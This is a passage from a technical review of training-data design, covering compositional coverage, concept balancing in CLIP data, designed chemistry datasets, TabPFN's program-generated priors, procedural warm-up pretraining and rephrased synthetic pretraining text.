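In the tasks above, the right container does not depend on the button. Wang and colleagues also built a task in which one part of the instruction changes what another part requires. The robot had to place two objects in different containers, but the instruction named a container only for the second object, so the robot had to avoid that container when placing the first.

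The team trained networks on 12 of 36 such tasks and varied how many pairings of first object and second container they included. Networks trained on all 12 pairings did best on new tasks and were least likely to put both objects into the same container by mistake. With only four pairings, networks also frequently failed to pick up the first object, probably because the choice of first object had become tied to the choice of second. Networks with fewer pairings did better on their training tasks because they had more practice at each pairing, so success in training was again a poor guide to performance on new tasks.

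Splitting the job into stages did not solve the problem. When the robot received only the part of the instruction for the current stage, it learned the independent tasks well from a small training set. But in the dependent task, the robot wasn't told about the second container when it had to avoid it, and no number of demonstrations could have supplied that information.

A designer should therefore collect the most examples for combinations of factors that jointly determine the right answer. In the recipe corpus, cooking time depends on ingredient and method together, so each combination of the two should appear in several recipes. Each combination of cuisine and diet may need only one recipe. Wang and colleagues expect longer tasks to require coverage of interactions among three or more factors. They have not tested whether the approach works for large pretrained models.

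### Testing on held-out combinations

Choosing the held-out combinations requires as much care as choosing the training set. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) grades them by how many factors differ from the nearest training combination, one at level 1 and two at level 2. Level-2 combinations are the more informative test because the model has to get two changes right at once.

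By this measure, the robot's 78.2% comes from an easy test. The array contains every pairing of object and container, so each of the 48 new tasks differs from a training task only in its button, which makes it level 1. To test how the model performs on pairs missing from the data, a developer has to leave some pairs out, at least in a trial run.

A held-out combination can also be equivalent to one in the training data, as when two different sequences of functions always give the same result. Pruthi and colleagues think that many reported successes by models that answer without intermediate steps may come from such flaws in the tests. Removing held-out items that have an equivalent in the training data lowers the score but makes it a better measure of generalisation.

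### Evening out data that already exists

Developers usually have some data already, and they can apply part of this procedure to it. OpenAI did so for CLIP. It searched for captions that matched about 500,000 queries and kept up to 20,000 pictures for each, according to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026). OpenAI did not release the data, but Xu and colleagues reconstructed the method in *Demystifying CLIP Data* (2024) and called it MetaCLIP.

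MetaCLIP starts with a list of concepts from Wikipedia and WordNet, a database of English words grouped by meaning. It finds every caption that contains each concept and then thins out the common ones. A picture that matches concept e stays with probability

$$p_{\text{keep}}(e) = \min\left(1, \frac{t}{n(e)}\right),$$

where n(e) is the number of matching pictures and t is a cap. With a cap of 20,000, a concept with 2 million pictures keeps about 1% of them, while a concept with 500 keeps them all.

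Xu and colleagues kept the model and training the same while changing the data. Training on 400 million pairs from Common Crawl gave 70.8% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 68.3% for CLIP's own data. Enlarging the dataset to a billion pairs without lengthening the training raised accuracy to 72.4%. Matching captions to the list without applying the cap gave worse results, so the balance mattered as well as the list.

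The cap applies to each concept separately, so it does not help with rare combinations of two common concepts. *MicroCLIP* (2026), a model for microscope images, applies the same formula to combinations of a cell structure and a cell line. Its cap is 5,000, so it keeps about a tenth of the images for a combination that has 50,000. It also adds rotated and mirrored copies for combinations with few images, but these copies do not show any new cells.

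*The Benefits of Balance* (2024) describes concept balancing as one step of a general procedure that reweights a dataset until its totals match a chosen distribution, and finds that this makes estimates from the data less variable. Like any curation, balancing cannot supply a combination that is entirely missing from the data.

Captions also don't reliably describe their pictures. *DINOv2 Meets Text* (2024) gives examples such as "click to enlarge", which wouldn't place a picture under any useful concept. Balancing the captions therefore leaves the pictures uneven, so the developers also balanced the pictures by grouping those with similar representations and drawing more evenly from the groups. Ordinary clustering creates many groups for the most common kinds of picture, so the method repeatedly clusters the groups' centres to reduce this imbalance. It needs no list of concepts and can pick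 up differences that nobody named, but the groups have no labels, so a designer can't easily tell what is missing.

English-only lists leave out much of the web. *Meta CLIP 2* (2025) extends the method to captions in other languages, which it estimates make up about 60% of the web. Covering more languages had made earlier models worse in English than English-only ones. *Meta CLIP 2* avoided this by using a larger model and 2.3 times as many training pairs, so that the other languages did not displace English examples.

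Adding more sources doesn't remove the need to check what they cover. Nguyen trained CLIP models on 15 million pictures from LAION, the photo collection YFCC, or an equal mix of the two. When the test pictures differed from those in training, models trained on the mix were less robust than models trained on the better source alone.

### Designed datasets in chemistry

Chemistry provides some of the clearest comparisons between designed and aggregated data. Researchers train neural networks to predict the energy of a group of atoms and the force on each atom, which lets them simulate materials much faster than with quantum mechanics. Each training example requires its own quantum-mechanical calculation, so redundant examples waste a lot of computing.

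OMat24, the largest dataset of inorganic materials, contains about 118 million structures. Its makers started with known crystals and produced many variants of each, for example by shifting the atoms or simulating heat. *Exploring the extremes* (Bochkarev, Lysogorskiy and colleagues, 2026) presents a designed alternative, SMAX, with 1.7 million structures. An algorithm generates arrangements of atoms and adjusts them so that each adds as much variety as possible to the dataset. The algorithm uses no information about which materials exist or are useful. The team then added low-energy structures, some of them from existing databases, so SMAX is not purely designed.

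They trained the same kind of network in the same way on each dataset. The table gives the average error in the predicted forces, in electronvolts per ångström.

| Training data | Error on OMat24 structures | Error on SMAX structures |
|---|---|---|
| OMat24, 118 million structures | 0.065 | 2.9 |
| SMAX, 1.7 million structures | 0.11 | 0.14 |

The OMat24 network was more accurate than the SMAX network on OMat24's kind of structure, but its errors were about 45 times as large on SMAX's. Bochkarev and colleagues point out that SMAX is a worst case for the OMat24 network and unlike most materials research, so tests from outside both datasets are fairer. The SMAX network had the lowest error on 16 of 21 defects in tungsten and beryllium materials. Its average error on the energy barriers of catalytic reactions was 0.26 electronvolts, compared with 0.37 for the OMat24 network. It also closely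 reproduced how tin behaves under strong compression, although the algorithm had no information about tin's crystal forms. This is good evidence that data can be useful for a purpose its designers did not specify.

The network trained on OMat24 was still more accurate on ordinary crystals. For 1,224 compounds of tungsten and beryllium, its average error was 0.017 electronvolts per atom, compared with 0.024 for the network trained on SMAX. A network trained on both datasets scored 0.017 on these crystals and 0.27 on the reaction barriers, close to the better single-dataset result in both cases.

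Much of OMat24 is redundant even for ordinary materials. In *Atoms that Matter*, Moerman, Poltavsky and colleagues (2026) trained networks on subsets containing 6.5 million of its 1.2 billion atoms, after setting aside structures with certain heavy elements. They chose some subsets at random and another with DIRECT, which groups structures by their representation in a pretrained network and samples from every group.

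Their own method, EnvTok, describes each atom by its element, its neighbours and the geometry of its bonds. A sodium atom in table salt, for example, has six chlorine neighbours in a regular arrangement. EnvTok then looks for a set of structures that covers every reasonably common description with the fewest atoms in total. Finding the exact minimum would take too long, so it builds up a set greedily and then removes structures that have become unnecessary. This is much like building a covering array, except that EnvTok can choose only from structures that already exist.

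| Training data | Error in formation energy (thousandths of an electronvolt per atom) | Extreme simulations that broke down | Error in lithium barriers (electronvolts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of OMat24 | 56 | 39% | 0.146 |
| Random subset | 63–68 | 27% | 0.148 |
| DIRECT | 74 | 11% | 0.116 |
| EnvTok | 63–68 | 8% | 0.124 |

Models trained on a random subset predicted formation energies about as well as those trained on a designed one, because even 1% of such a repetitive dataset contains the common environments many times over. Design mattered in simulations that heated and compressed materials to extremes, and in predicting the energy barrier to a lithium ion moving into a gap in a crystal, a situation absent from OMat24. The barrier figures cover only materials for which the test and OMat24 used matching calculations. The full dataset's poor results in the extreme simulations may partly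 reflect the different batch size the team used for the subsets.

The experiment also shows the effect of an incomplete list. OMat24 contains only solid, three-dimensional materials, and EnvTok cannot describe an atom next to empty space well. EnvTok did about as well as random selection on test structures such as surfaces and isolated clusters. DIRECT, which uses learned features instead of named ones, did better on most of them.

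Other chemists generate the combinations directly. In *Massive Atomic Diversity*, Mazitov, Chorna and colleagues (2025) report that networks trained on their dataset of fewer than 100,000 structures were competitive with networks trained on 100 to 1,000 times as many. *PET-MAD, a lightweight universal interatomic potential for advanced materials modeling* (2025) compares one network trained on this dataset with four others that differ from it in design as well as data, so the comparison is less controlled than the one with SMAX.

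*High-quality, high-information datasets for universal atomistic machine learning* (Malosso, Bigi and colleagues, 2026) describes an enlarged version with 362,646 structures and 102 elements. The team generated every pair of elements at ten distances and every group of three once. There are 182,104 possible groups of three, counting those that repeat an element, but the main subset for them contains only 92,278 structures. The gap is probably due to calculations that failed or gave extreme or inconsistent results. A finished dataset can therefore cover far fewer combinations than its design included.

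As a stress test, Malosso and colleagues simulated a particle made of one atom of each of the 102 elements, a combination that no list of pairs and triples would include. The simulation remained stable, with force errors of about 0.15 electronvolts per ångström, compared with 0.03 on their ordinary test set. However, the networks had trained on OMat24 before they trained on the designed structures.

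## Pretraining on data generated by a program

For some kinds of data, a developer can write a program that generates any number of training examples with correct answers. The program then defines the whole training distribution, so there is nothing to scrape or filter. This approach is most developed for tabular data. Researchers have also tried it as a short first stage in training language models.

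### How TabPFN gets its training tables

TabPFN is a model that fills in a missing column of a table. Given the records of 500 past patients, including whether each recovered, and the records of 50 new patients, it estimates each new patient's chance of recovery. The usual tools for this job are gradient-boosted decision trees, which combine many small trees of yes-or-no questions and need fresh training for every table. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, instead pretrained a single transformer on about 100 million artificial tables. For each table, their program takes five steps:

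1. It draws the table's general properties at random, such as the number of rows and columns.
2. It draws a random causal graph, a set of points joined by arrows that never form a loop. An arrow means that one quantity affects another.
3. For every row, it feeds random numbers into the points that have no incoming arrows and passes them along the arrows. Each arrow applies a randomly chosen function, such as a small neural network or a decision tree, and adds noise.
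4. It picks some points as the table's columns and one as the label to predict. The remaining points stay hidden.
5. It roughens the result to resemble real data, for example by rounding numbers or deleting cells.

Suppose that in one graph age affects both grey hair and blood pressure, and blood pressure affects the risk of a stroke. (The real program doesn't name its quantities.) If the program picks grey hair as a column and stroke as the label, and leaves age hidden, grey hair helps to predict strokes without causing them. Real tables contain many such relationships.

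During training, the transformer predicts the hidden labels of some rows from the rest of the table. Every table comes from a new graph, so memorising earlier tables helps little, and the model has to infer each relationship from the labelled rows. This is in-context learning, as in the regression tasks of Raventós and colleagues. After pretraining, the model predicts missing labels in real tables the same way, with its parameters fixed. Pretraining took two weeks on eight consumer graphics cards.

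### Why this approximates Bayesian prediction

A Bayesian prediction starts from a prior, which gives a probability to every process that might have produced the data. The labelled rows D then raise the probability of processes that fit them. The prediction for a new row x averages over all processes φ, weighted by these updated probabilities:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \varphi)\, p(\varphi \mid D)\, d\varphi.$$

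Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a realistic prior. As Neuralk-AI's *Seldon TFM family* (2026), a report on a family of similar models, explains, pretraining approximates it by minimising the average loss on tables drawn from the prior. That loss splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log q_\theta(y \mid x, D)\right] = \text{unavoidable loss} + \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q_\theta)\right].$$

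The second part measures how far the model's probabilities q<sub>θ</sub> are from the Bayesian ones, and it is zero only when they are equal.

For example, a program might make two kinds of table equally often, one in which 80% of the labels are "yes" and one in which 20% are. If a table begins yes, yes, no, it is four times as likely to be of the first kind, because the first kind begins this way with probability 0.128 and the second with probability 0.032. The chance that the next label is "yes" is therefore 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%.

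The model does not need to be taught this calculation. Of the training tables that begin "yes, yes, no", 68% continue with "yes", so predicting 68% gives the lowest loss. If the program made the first kind of table nine times as often as the second, the figure would be 78%. The designer therefore sets the prior by choosing how often the program makes each kind. *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) points out that TabPFN's uncertainty estimates also depend on this choice.

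### Results on real tables

Hollmann and colleagues tested TabPFN on 57 real datasets with up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns. They rescaled the scores so that the best method on each dataset got 1 and the worst got 0. On the 29 classification datasets, TabPFN with default settings averaged a score of 0.939 and a running time of 2.8 seconds. CatBoost, a leading tree method, averaged 0.752 with default settings and 0.822 after up to four hours of tuning. AutoGluon, which tunes and combines many models, reached 0.914 in four hours.

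Rescaling makes small differences look large, and CatBoost still won on some datasets. A more concrete result is that TabPFN, with half the rows, did as well as the next-best method with all of them. But TabPFN took 0.2 seconds to make a prediction for one new row, while CatBoost took 0.0002 seconds.

Later versions of TabPFN accept far larger tables, according to *TabPFN-3* (2026) and *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), both reports by Prior Labs, the company that now develops the model.

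| Version | Released | Most rows | Most columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN v1 | 2023 | 1,000 | 100 |
| TabPFN v2 (the 2025 results above) | January 2025 | 10,000 | 500 |
| TabPFN-2.5 | November 2025 | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| TabPFN-3 | May 2026 | 1,000,000 | 2,000 (tested with 200 at full length) |
| TabPFN-3.5 | September 2026 | 1,000,000 | 6,000 |

At its release, TabPFN-3.5 ranked first on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 real datasets. By 16 November 2026, LimiX-2, Kumo-Tabular and Seldon held the top three places for classification. Neuralk-AI trained Seldon only on tables generated by a program. Seldon's smallest version, with only 27 million parameters, came seventh of 109 entries overall.

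BeyondArena is a harder benchmark, in which the test rows may come from a later period or from a group missing from the labelled rows, such as a new hospital. TabPFN-3.5 ranked first overall, but tuned combinations of ordinary neural networks, trained on each table separately, did better on large tables and on those split by time or group. On tables with at most 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matched the best methods on both time and group splits. The new models have shown no advantage in some fields, as *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* found for medicine.

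### What the program leaves out

If the prior gives a process a probability of zero, no amount of data can raise that probability. Suppose an ideal Bayesian model whose prior is the program with two kinds of table is given a real table in which 55 of the first 100 labels are "yes". It would calculate that the table is about a million times as likely to be of the first kind as the second, and would predict "yes" with a probability of 80%. More rows would only make it more certain. Testing the model on fresh tables from the same program would not expose the error, because those tables are of the same two kinds.

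Trained networks only approximate this calculation, and the regression models of Raventós and colleagues did generalise beyond their pretraining tasks once there were enough of those tasks. Still, a mismatch between the prior and real data can cause harm that is hard to foresee. *Characterizing the Separability Gap in Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Kobialka, Hülskamp and colleagues, 2026) shows that common generators make the columns and the rule for the labels depend on each other. Because of this dependence, when a real table lies outside the prior, the model can give more weight to processes that fit the columns well but the labels badly.

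Researchers have tried to judge generators before pretraining on their output by measuring how closely the artificial tables resemble real ones. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) reports that this has had limited success. *Mitra* (Zhang, Robinson and colleagues, 2025) describes the principles for designing a good prior as poorly understood. In practice, developers pretrain a model, test it on real tables and add whatever turns out to be missing.

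The history of TabPFN follows this pattern. TabPFN-2.5 performed poorly on quantities that oscillate rapidly, so Prior Labs improved the oscillating functions in the generator for TabPFN-3. It also added tables with spatial structure, tables ordered in time, and tasks that require extrapolation. BeyondArena then revealed weaknesses on tables with very many columns, on categories with very many values and on new groups, so Prior Labs adjusted the generator for TabPFN-3.5. Prior Labs also changed the network in both versions, so the gains cannot be attributed to the generator alone.

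A model with a good average score on real tables can still do badly on particular patterns. Neuralk-AI built artificial tests for which the best possible accuracy is known. In one, the label depends on whether an odd or even number of eight columns contain a 1, and 5% of the labels are wrong. Seldon reached the maximum of 95.4%. Kumo-Tabular, which ranks above Seldon on TabArena, scored 67.4%, and guessing gives about 50%. In another test, the label flips back and forth rapidly as a number increases, and the model TabICLv2 did no better than guessing. Such patterns may be rare in real tables, but a user whose table contains one would get poor predictions from a highly ranked model.

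### Whether real tables help

*Real-TabPFN* (2025) reports that further pretraining of TabPFN v2 on selected real tables improved its results on most datasets. TabPFN-3, though pretrained only on artificial tables, later beat a tuned combination of Real-TabPFN-2.5 models by 72 Elo points on TabArena, which corresponds to winning about 60% of comparisons. A better generator and network therefore helped more than real tables had helped the earlier version, though adding real tables to TabPFN-3's training data might improve it further.

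Real tables are scarce, and many of the public ones serve as benchmarks. *FTFM* (2026) trains on real and artificial tables in equal parts in its later stages. It excludes 15 of its 123 real tables because they overlap with two benchmarks, and gets more out of the rest by hiding a different column each time.

For databases with several linked tables, pretraining on both artificial and real data seems to work best. *PluRel* (2026) reports better average results from artificial data followed by real data than from real data alone. In *Path to Prior-Data Fitted Relational Models via Learned Latent Multi-table Representations* (2026), pretraining on artificial data alone worked better than pretraining on a narrow set of real databases, apparently because the model trained on the real databases overfitted to their layouts. Pretraining on real data and then artificial data worked best.

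### Brackets and cellular automata before text

Language models can also train on data from a program, but only as a warm-up before ordinary text. Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, tried several simple generators. One produces correctly nested brackets, such as ([{}]). Others produce a list followed by the same list sorted, reversed or without duplicates. Another runs Rule 110, a cellular automaton that repeatedly updates a row of 0s and 1s, where each cell's next value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours.

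They trained tiny transformers on one kind of data, then on a test task. The table gives accuracy in per cent for two of the generators. In the recall task, the model must give the value paired with a given marker in a list of 30 pairs.

| Warm-up data | Recall | Addition | Addition with digits reversed | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3 | 59.1 | 76.4 | 82.7 |
| Removing duplicates | 18.9 | 53.4 | 44.6 | 93.5 |
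| Rule 110 | 10.5 | 69.6 | 91.0 | 76.9 |
| Attention layers from the first, other layers from the second | 94.4 | 80.3 | 82.9 | 99.4 |

Each generator improved some skills and harmed others. Warming up on duplicate removal helped with sorting but badly hurt reversed addition, while Rule 110 had the opposite effect. Nested brackets, not shown here, raised recall to 98%. The last row shows a network that combines parts of two warmed-up networks. Attention layers combine information from different positions in a sequence, and the other layers process each position separately. The benefit vanished when the team shuffled the warm-up sequences, so it came from the order of the symbols rather than their frequencies.

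The team then trained models of about 124 million parameters on text, code and mathematics. After a warm-up of 2.1 million tokens, a model needed only 55% of the web text to reach the same loss as one without it, so the warm-up replaced about 295 million of 655 million tokens. For code, a warm-up of the same length reduced the data needed to 67%, and for mathematics, 10.4 million tokens reduced it to 86%. A longer warm-up did not always help more.

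These runs were short, at about five tokens of web text per parameter, and a head start could fade with longer training. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) offers more encouraging evidence on this point. Its automata run on a 12 by 12 grid, and each cell has ten possible states. A small neural network with random parameters sets a new rule for every sequence. The language model must infer this rule from the earlier grids, much as TabPFN must infer a relationship from labelled rows. The team discarded sequences that a compression program could shrink by half or more, because these were too predictable.

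A model with 3 billion parameters was warmed up on 164 million tokens from the automata, then trained on 98 billion tokens of educational web text. Its final perplexity was about 6% lower than that of a model trained without the warm-up, and it matched that model's final result after roughly 61 billion tokens, or 1.6 times as fast. The relative gain in speed grew during training. In a separate comparison, a warm-up on automata data worked better than one on 1.6 billion tokens of educational text.

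Gains on tests of skill were less even. The models in these tests had 1.6 billion parameters.

| Test | Without warm-up | With automata |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics, solved within 32 attempts | 36.6% | 37.9% |
| BigBench-Lite, a mixed set of tasks, solved within 4 attempts | 25.9% | 36.5% |
| HumanEval, writing code, first attempt | – | improvement not statistically significant |

The best automata were also simpler for code than for mathematics and web text. A developer may therefore need to match even meaningless data to its intended use.

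Why this kind of pretraining works remains unclear. Lee and colleagues found that most of the benefit comes from the attention layers. Jiang and colleagues found the same for pure code, but for natural language the other layers mattered more. Researchers are still trying more kinds of data. *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (2026) compares data generated by grammars and automata with human-made music and natural protein sequences.

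### Why tables suit the method better than language

Artificial data can make up all of the pretraining for a table model, but it made up about 4% at most in these experiments with language models. The main reason is that the two kinds of model get the information they need for a prediction from different sources. Hollmann and colleagues note that a word means much the same in every document, whereas the same number can mean a dose in one table and a temperature in another. A table model therefore gains little from remembering particular values. It needs general ways of finding relationships, and a short program can generate unlimited examples to learn them from.

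A language model also needs facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France, which no sorting exercise or automaton contains. A program can output such a fact only if the programmer put it in, so to cover what people write about, the programmer would have to supply most of the contents of a corpus.

The same difficulty appears in tables when the meaning of their text matters. In *PluRel*, artificial data slightly worsened results on some tasks, mostly ones where an earlier model had done worse when it wasn't given the meaning of the tables' contents. The freely available version of TabPFN-3 accepts only numbers and categories. Prior Labs offers a separate version for columns of free text, such as product names or customer reviews.

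## Text written by language models as pretraining data

A language model can write about history or cookery, unlike a short program, because it has trained on what people wrote about them. Many developers now use one model, the generator, to write part of another model's pretraining text. This text can be cleaner and easier to learn from than the web pages it derives from, but it is less clear whether it can contain anything new.

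### Rephrasing, textbooks and seed expansion

Developers use generators in three main ways. In rephrasing, the generator receives a web page and writes the same content in another form. In textbook generation, it receives a topic or an outline and writes the content from what it learned in training. In seed expansion, it receives a passage chosen by the developer, called a seed, and writes many texts about it under different constraints.

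Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, give two rephrasings of a shop page for an intercooler, a part that cools the air entering a turbocharged engine. According to the page, the intercooler has twice the cooling area of the original part, lets the engine produce more power, fits Porsche 911s from 1978 to 1989 and comes in silver or black. The last two rows of the table are invented examples of what the other methods might do with the same page.

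| Method | What the generator receives | What it writes |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing as an article | The page | The same claims in full sentences, without the menu text |
| Rephrasing as questions and answers | The page | Nine questions, such as what the larger size is for, with short answers |
| Textbook generation | A ten-chapter outline on car engines, based on the page | A chapter for college students on why air heats up when a turbocharger compresses it, with exercises |
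| Seed expansion | The page and some constraints: informal reader, simple question, false premise | A question about fitting the part to a 1995 model, and an answer explaining that the page lists no model after 1989 |

Rephrasing can introduce errors. In the question-and-answer version, one question is about the cooling area of the original part, but the answer is that this area is 100% more than the original part's. The version also turns "Bolts in stock location", which means that the new part attaches where the old one did, into a statement about where the bolts go.

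Textbook generation became well known in 2023 through Microsoft's phi models. *It's All Training* reports that Phi-1.5, with 1.3 billion parameters, trained mostly on synthetic textbooks and matched the scores of much larger models. Hugging Face followed with Cosmopedia, an open collection of over 39 million textbooks, blog posts and stories. Both projects relied heavily on one kind of prompt, which made the texts too alike. Later phi models again included selected web text.

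In 2024, Maini and colleagues introduced WRAP, a method that uses a language model to rephrase web pages. Because the page supplies the facts, the model can be smaller than one that has to supply them itself. Datology AI's *BeyondWeb*, a 2025 study of synthetic pretraining text, reports that WRAP made pretraining more than three times as fast.

### What rephrasing adds to web text

For Nemotron-CC, Su and colleagues prompted a 12-billion-parameter language model differently depending on the quality of each page. The model rewrote low-quality pages in the style of Wikipedia to remove noise and errors. It turned high-quality pages into Wikipedia-style articles, question-and-answer pairs, condensed passages, extracts of the main knowledge and lists of facts. The 451 billion tokens of high-quality text yielded about 1.5 trillion tokens of synthetic text.

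The experiments used models with 8 billion parameters, each trained on 1 trillion tokens. Replacing low-quality pages with rephrased versions raised average accuracy on ten tests from 52.5% to 54.0%, although MMLU fell from 48.2% to 47.1%. In another comparison, replacing four of eight passes over the high-quality pages with synthetic text raised the average from 55.8% to 56.7%. The team did not check whether the rephrased text was accurate or faithful to its sources, and suggests that false information may explain some of the lower scores.

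Yu and Xiong (2026), in *RePro*, trained a generator to be faithful, using reinforcement learning on eight rephrasings of each web page. The reward for a rephrasing is

$$r = 3\,(Q_{\text{new}} - Q_{\text{old}}) + m + s + l,$$

where Q is a quality score from another language model. The other terms are each 1 or 0: m is 1 if the meaning is similar enough, s if the text keeps its structure, and l if it is at most 25% longer than the original. A version that raises the quality score by two points but fails all three checks gets a reward of 6. So does a version that raises it by one point and passes them all.

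Yu and Xiong took the best-scoring tenth of a web sample and added an equal amount of rephrased text. The table shows average scores on 22 tasks, adjusted so that guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 100.

| Training text | 400 million parameters | 1.4 billion | 2.8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best web pages only | 19.0 | 28.6 | 35.4 |
| With WRAP | 19.5 | 28.3 | 34.0 |
| With text from a 70-billion-parameter generator (ReWire) | 20.1 | 29.0 | 35.6 |
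| With RePro, 1-billion-parameter generator | 21.7 | 29.7 | 36.7 |

RePro's gain over web pages alone was 14.5% for the smallest model and 3.7% for the largest, though the largest model's gain rose to 4.7% with longer training. WRAP made the largest model worse. Yu and Xiong suggest that larger models are harmed more when rephrasing reduces variety or departs from the original text. The smallest model scored 21.7 with text from a 4-billion-parameter generator trained with the faithfulness rewards, and 19.5 when the generator was trained without them.

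Rephrasing also recovered text that a filter would have discarded. Almost two thirds of the rephrased documents that Yu and Xiong kept came from pages below their quality threshold. Adding the next-best web pages instead of rephrased text lowered the score of the 1.4-billion-parameter model from 28.6 to 27.1.

### How much synthetic text to use

Kang and colleagues trained over 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They compared unfiltered Common Crawl text with synthetic text that a 7-billion-parameter model wrote as articles, questions and answers, or textbooks. Their main experiments used 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% synthetic text. They measured loss on WikiText and 14 kinds of text from the Pile, such as books, patents and medical papers.

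In longer runs, models trained on one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached a given loss 5 to 10 times as fast as models trained on web text alone. Rephrased text alone was no faster than web text, and textbook text alone was clearly worse. Mixtures with one third textbook text began to help after about 20 billion training tokens, while those with two thirds gave worse results than web text alone.

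The web text was unfiltered, so ordinary filtering might account for part of the speed-up. Some tests by Datology AI and by Yu and Xiong compared synthetic text with selected web pages, and the benefits were smaller than a factor of 5 to 10 might suggest.

Kang and colleagues also tested ten shares of model-written text, from 0% to 100%. The best share of rephrased articles was consistently about 30%. For question-and-answer text, the best share fell from about 50% in small runs towards 30% in larger ones. For textbooks, it was often below 5% in small runs and rose with scale. They tested no share between 20% and 50%, so the 30% figure is approximate.

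Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, found a much higher best share, between 60% and 80%. The team, mostly at Hugging Face, trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on 21 billion tokens and compared their average scores on 12 benchmarks. The table shows the results for four kinds of rephrasing, compared with a score of 13.8 for DCLM's filtered web text.

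| Form of the rephrased text | Synthetic text only | Half synthetic, half web |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical problems with solutions | 15.2 | 15.3 |
| Tables with a question | 13.7 | 14.8 |
| Frequently asked questions | 13.1 | 14.5 |
| Tutorials | 12.3 | 14.3 |

Mixing clearly helped with three of the four kinds of synthetic text. For the fourth, mathematical problems, the difference was smaller than the variation between repeated runs. Training on those problems alone gave better results than training on DCLM's text, which seems to contradict the finding that purely synthetic text has no advantage.

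The different measures probably explain much of the disagreement. Kang's team measured how well a model predicts ordinary writing, and training on ordinary writing prepares a model well for that. Niklaus's team mostly measured how well a model answers questions, and much of their synthetic text consists of questions and answers. The best share therefore depends on the measure, and a developer would have to find it by experiment, as with any other domain in a mixture.

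Kang and colleagues also extrapolated to larger models trained on 50 billion tokens and predicted that training only on rephrased text would work less well than training on web text. But another of their fits predicted that most kinds of synthetic text would reach a lower final loss than web text if data and model size were unlimited. Their largest model had only 3 billion parameters, so neither prediction is strong evidence about current large models.

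Developers of large models use this kind of text. Niklaus and colleagues list Arcee's Trinity Large, the subject of a 2026 technical report, among recent models that used hundreds of billions of synthetic tokens in pretraining. *It's All Training* lists Trinity Large and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, also from 2026, among major models that rely on some form of rephrasing. These descriptions don't give the synthetic share of each corpus, but about 30% of the tokens in Nemotron-CC are synthetic.

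### Source quality, generator size and variety

Datology AI sells data curation, and BeyondWeb is part of its product, so it has a commercial interest in showing that careful curation works. Its comparisons of individual choices are still useful because they change one thing at a time. The models had 1 billion parameters and were trained on 20 billion tokens, half from good web pages. The table shows how the source of the other half affected average accuracy on 14 benchmarks.

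| Other half of the training text | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Low-quality web pages | 45.6 |
| Rephrased low-quality pages | 48.6 |
| Rephrased versions of the good pages already in the first half | 49.2 |
| BeyondWeb's full method | 50.4 |

Datology AI concludes that the quality of the source matters more than its novelty. Rephrasing good sources gave a better result than rephrasing low-quality pages, even though the good sources repeated information already in the training data. But the difference was only 0.6 points, while rephrasing the low-quality pages gained 3.0, so a developer with too little good text could benefit from rephrasing the rest. Niklaus and colleagues also found that replacing half of a corpus of educational web pages with rephrased low-quality pages raised the score from 11.8 to 13.0.

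Datology AI's headline result is harder to interpret. A model with 8 billion parameters reached the same accuracy 7.7 times as fast when trained on a mixture that included BeyondWeb text as when trained on RedPajama, a lightly cleaned web corpus. The BeyondWeb text came from a selected part of DCLM, so the comparison combines the effects of better sources and rephrasing. The speedup over a mixture with Nemotron-CC's best synthetic text was 2.7-fold.

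A very large generator seems to be unnecessary for rephrasing.

| Study | Generators compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | Llama 3 with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters | 8 billion was better than 3 billion; 70 billion was no better for questions and worse for articles |
| Datology AI | Llama 3 with 1, 3 and 8 billion | Accuracy of 47.3%, 48.8% and 49.2% |
| Niklaus and colleagues | Gemma 3 with 270 million to 27 billion | 13.8 with the smallest, 15.3 with 1 billion and 14.8 with the largest |

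How large the generator needs to be depends on the task. Niklaus and colleagues got better results from a 4-billion-parameter generator than from a 1-billion-parameter one when they used a complicated prompt that required planning before rewriting. The generator's size also has a large effect on compute. They produced 486 billion tokens in about 14,700 GPU-hours with a 1.7-billion-parameter generator, while an earlier project needed about 352,000 GPU-hours to produce 400 billion tokens with a 70-billion-parameter one.

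Models trained on SmolLM2's text were better than those trained on Qwen 3's, even though SmolLM2 followed instructions less reliably. In a sample of 1,000 mathematical problems, Qwen 3 always included a problem and a solution, while SmolLM2 gave a complete solution only 68% of the time. Niklaus and colleagues attribute the better results to the greater variety of SmolLM2's text. In a larger sample, 7,619 of 10,000 texts from Qwen 3 began with the word "Problem", whereas SmolLM2 used 1,897 different openings. SmolLM2 had also been trained on rewriting tasks, so variety may not be the whole explanation.

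Variety seems to matter more in longer training runs. When Datology AI trained 1-billion-parameter models on 1 trillion tokens, the benefit of BeyondWeb's varied formats kept growing, while models trained with the other synthetic datasets began to overfit.

### SYNTH: a corpus expanded from chosen articles

Rephrasing keeps the subjects of the source pages. For SYNTH, a corpus of almost 80 billion tokens in eight languages, the company Pleias and its academic partners chose the subjects themselves. They seeded it with 58,698 Wikipedia articles. About 50,000 are "vital articles", which Wikipedia's editors consider most important, and the rest cover law, medicine and chemistry in more depth. The team added 3,727 pages from Wikibooks, mostly recipes, and 130 documents on recent events, AI research and the models themselves.

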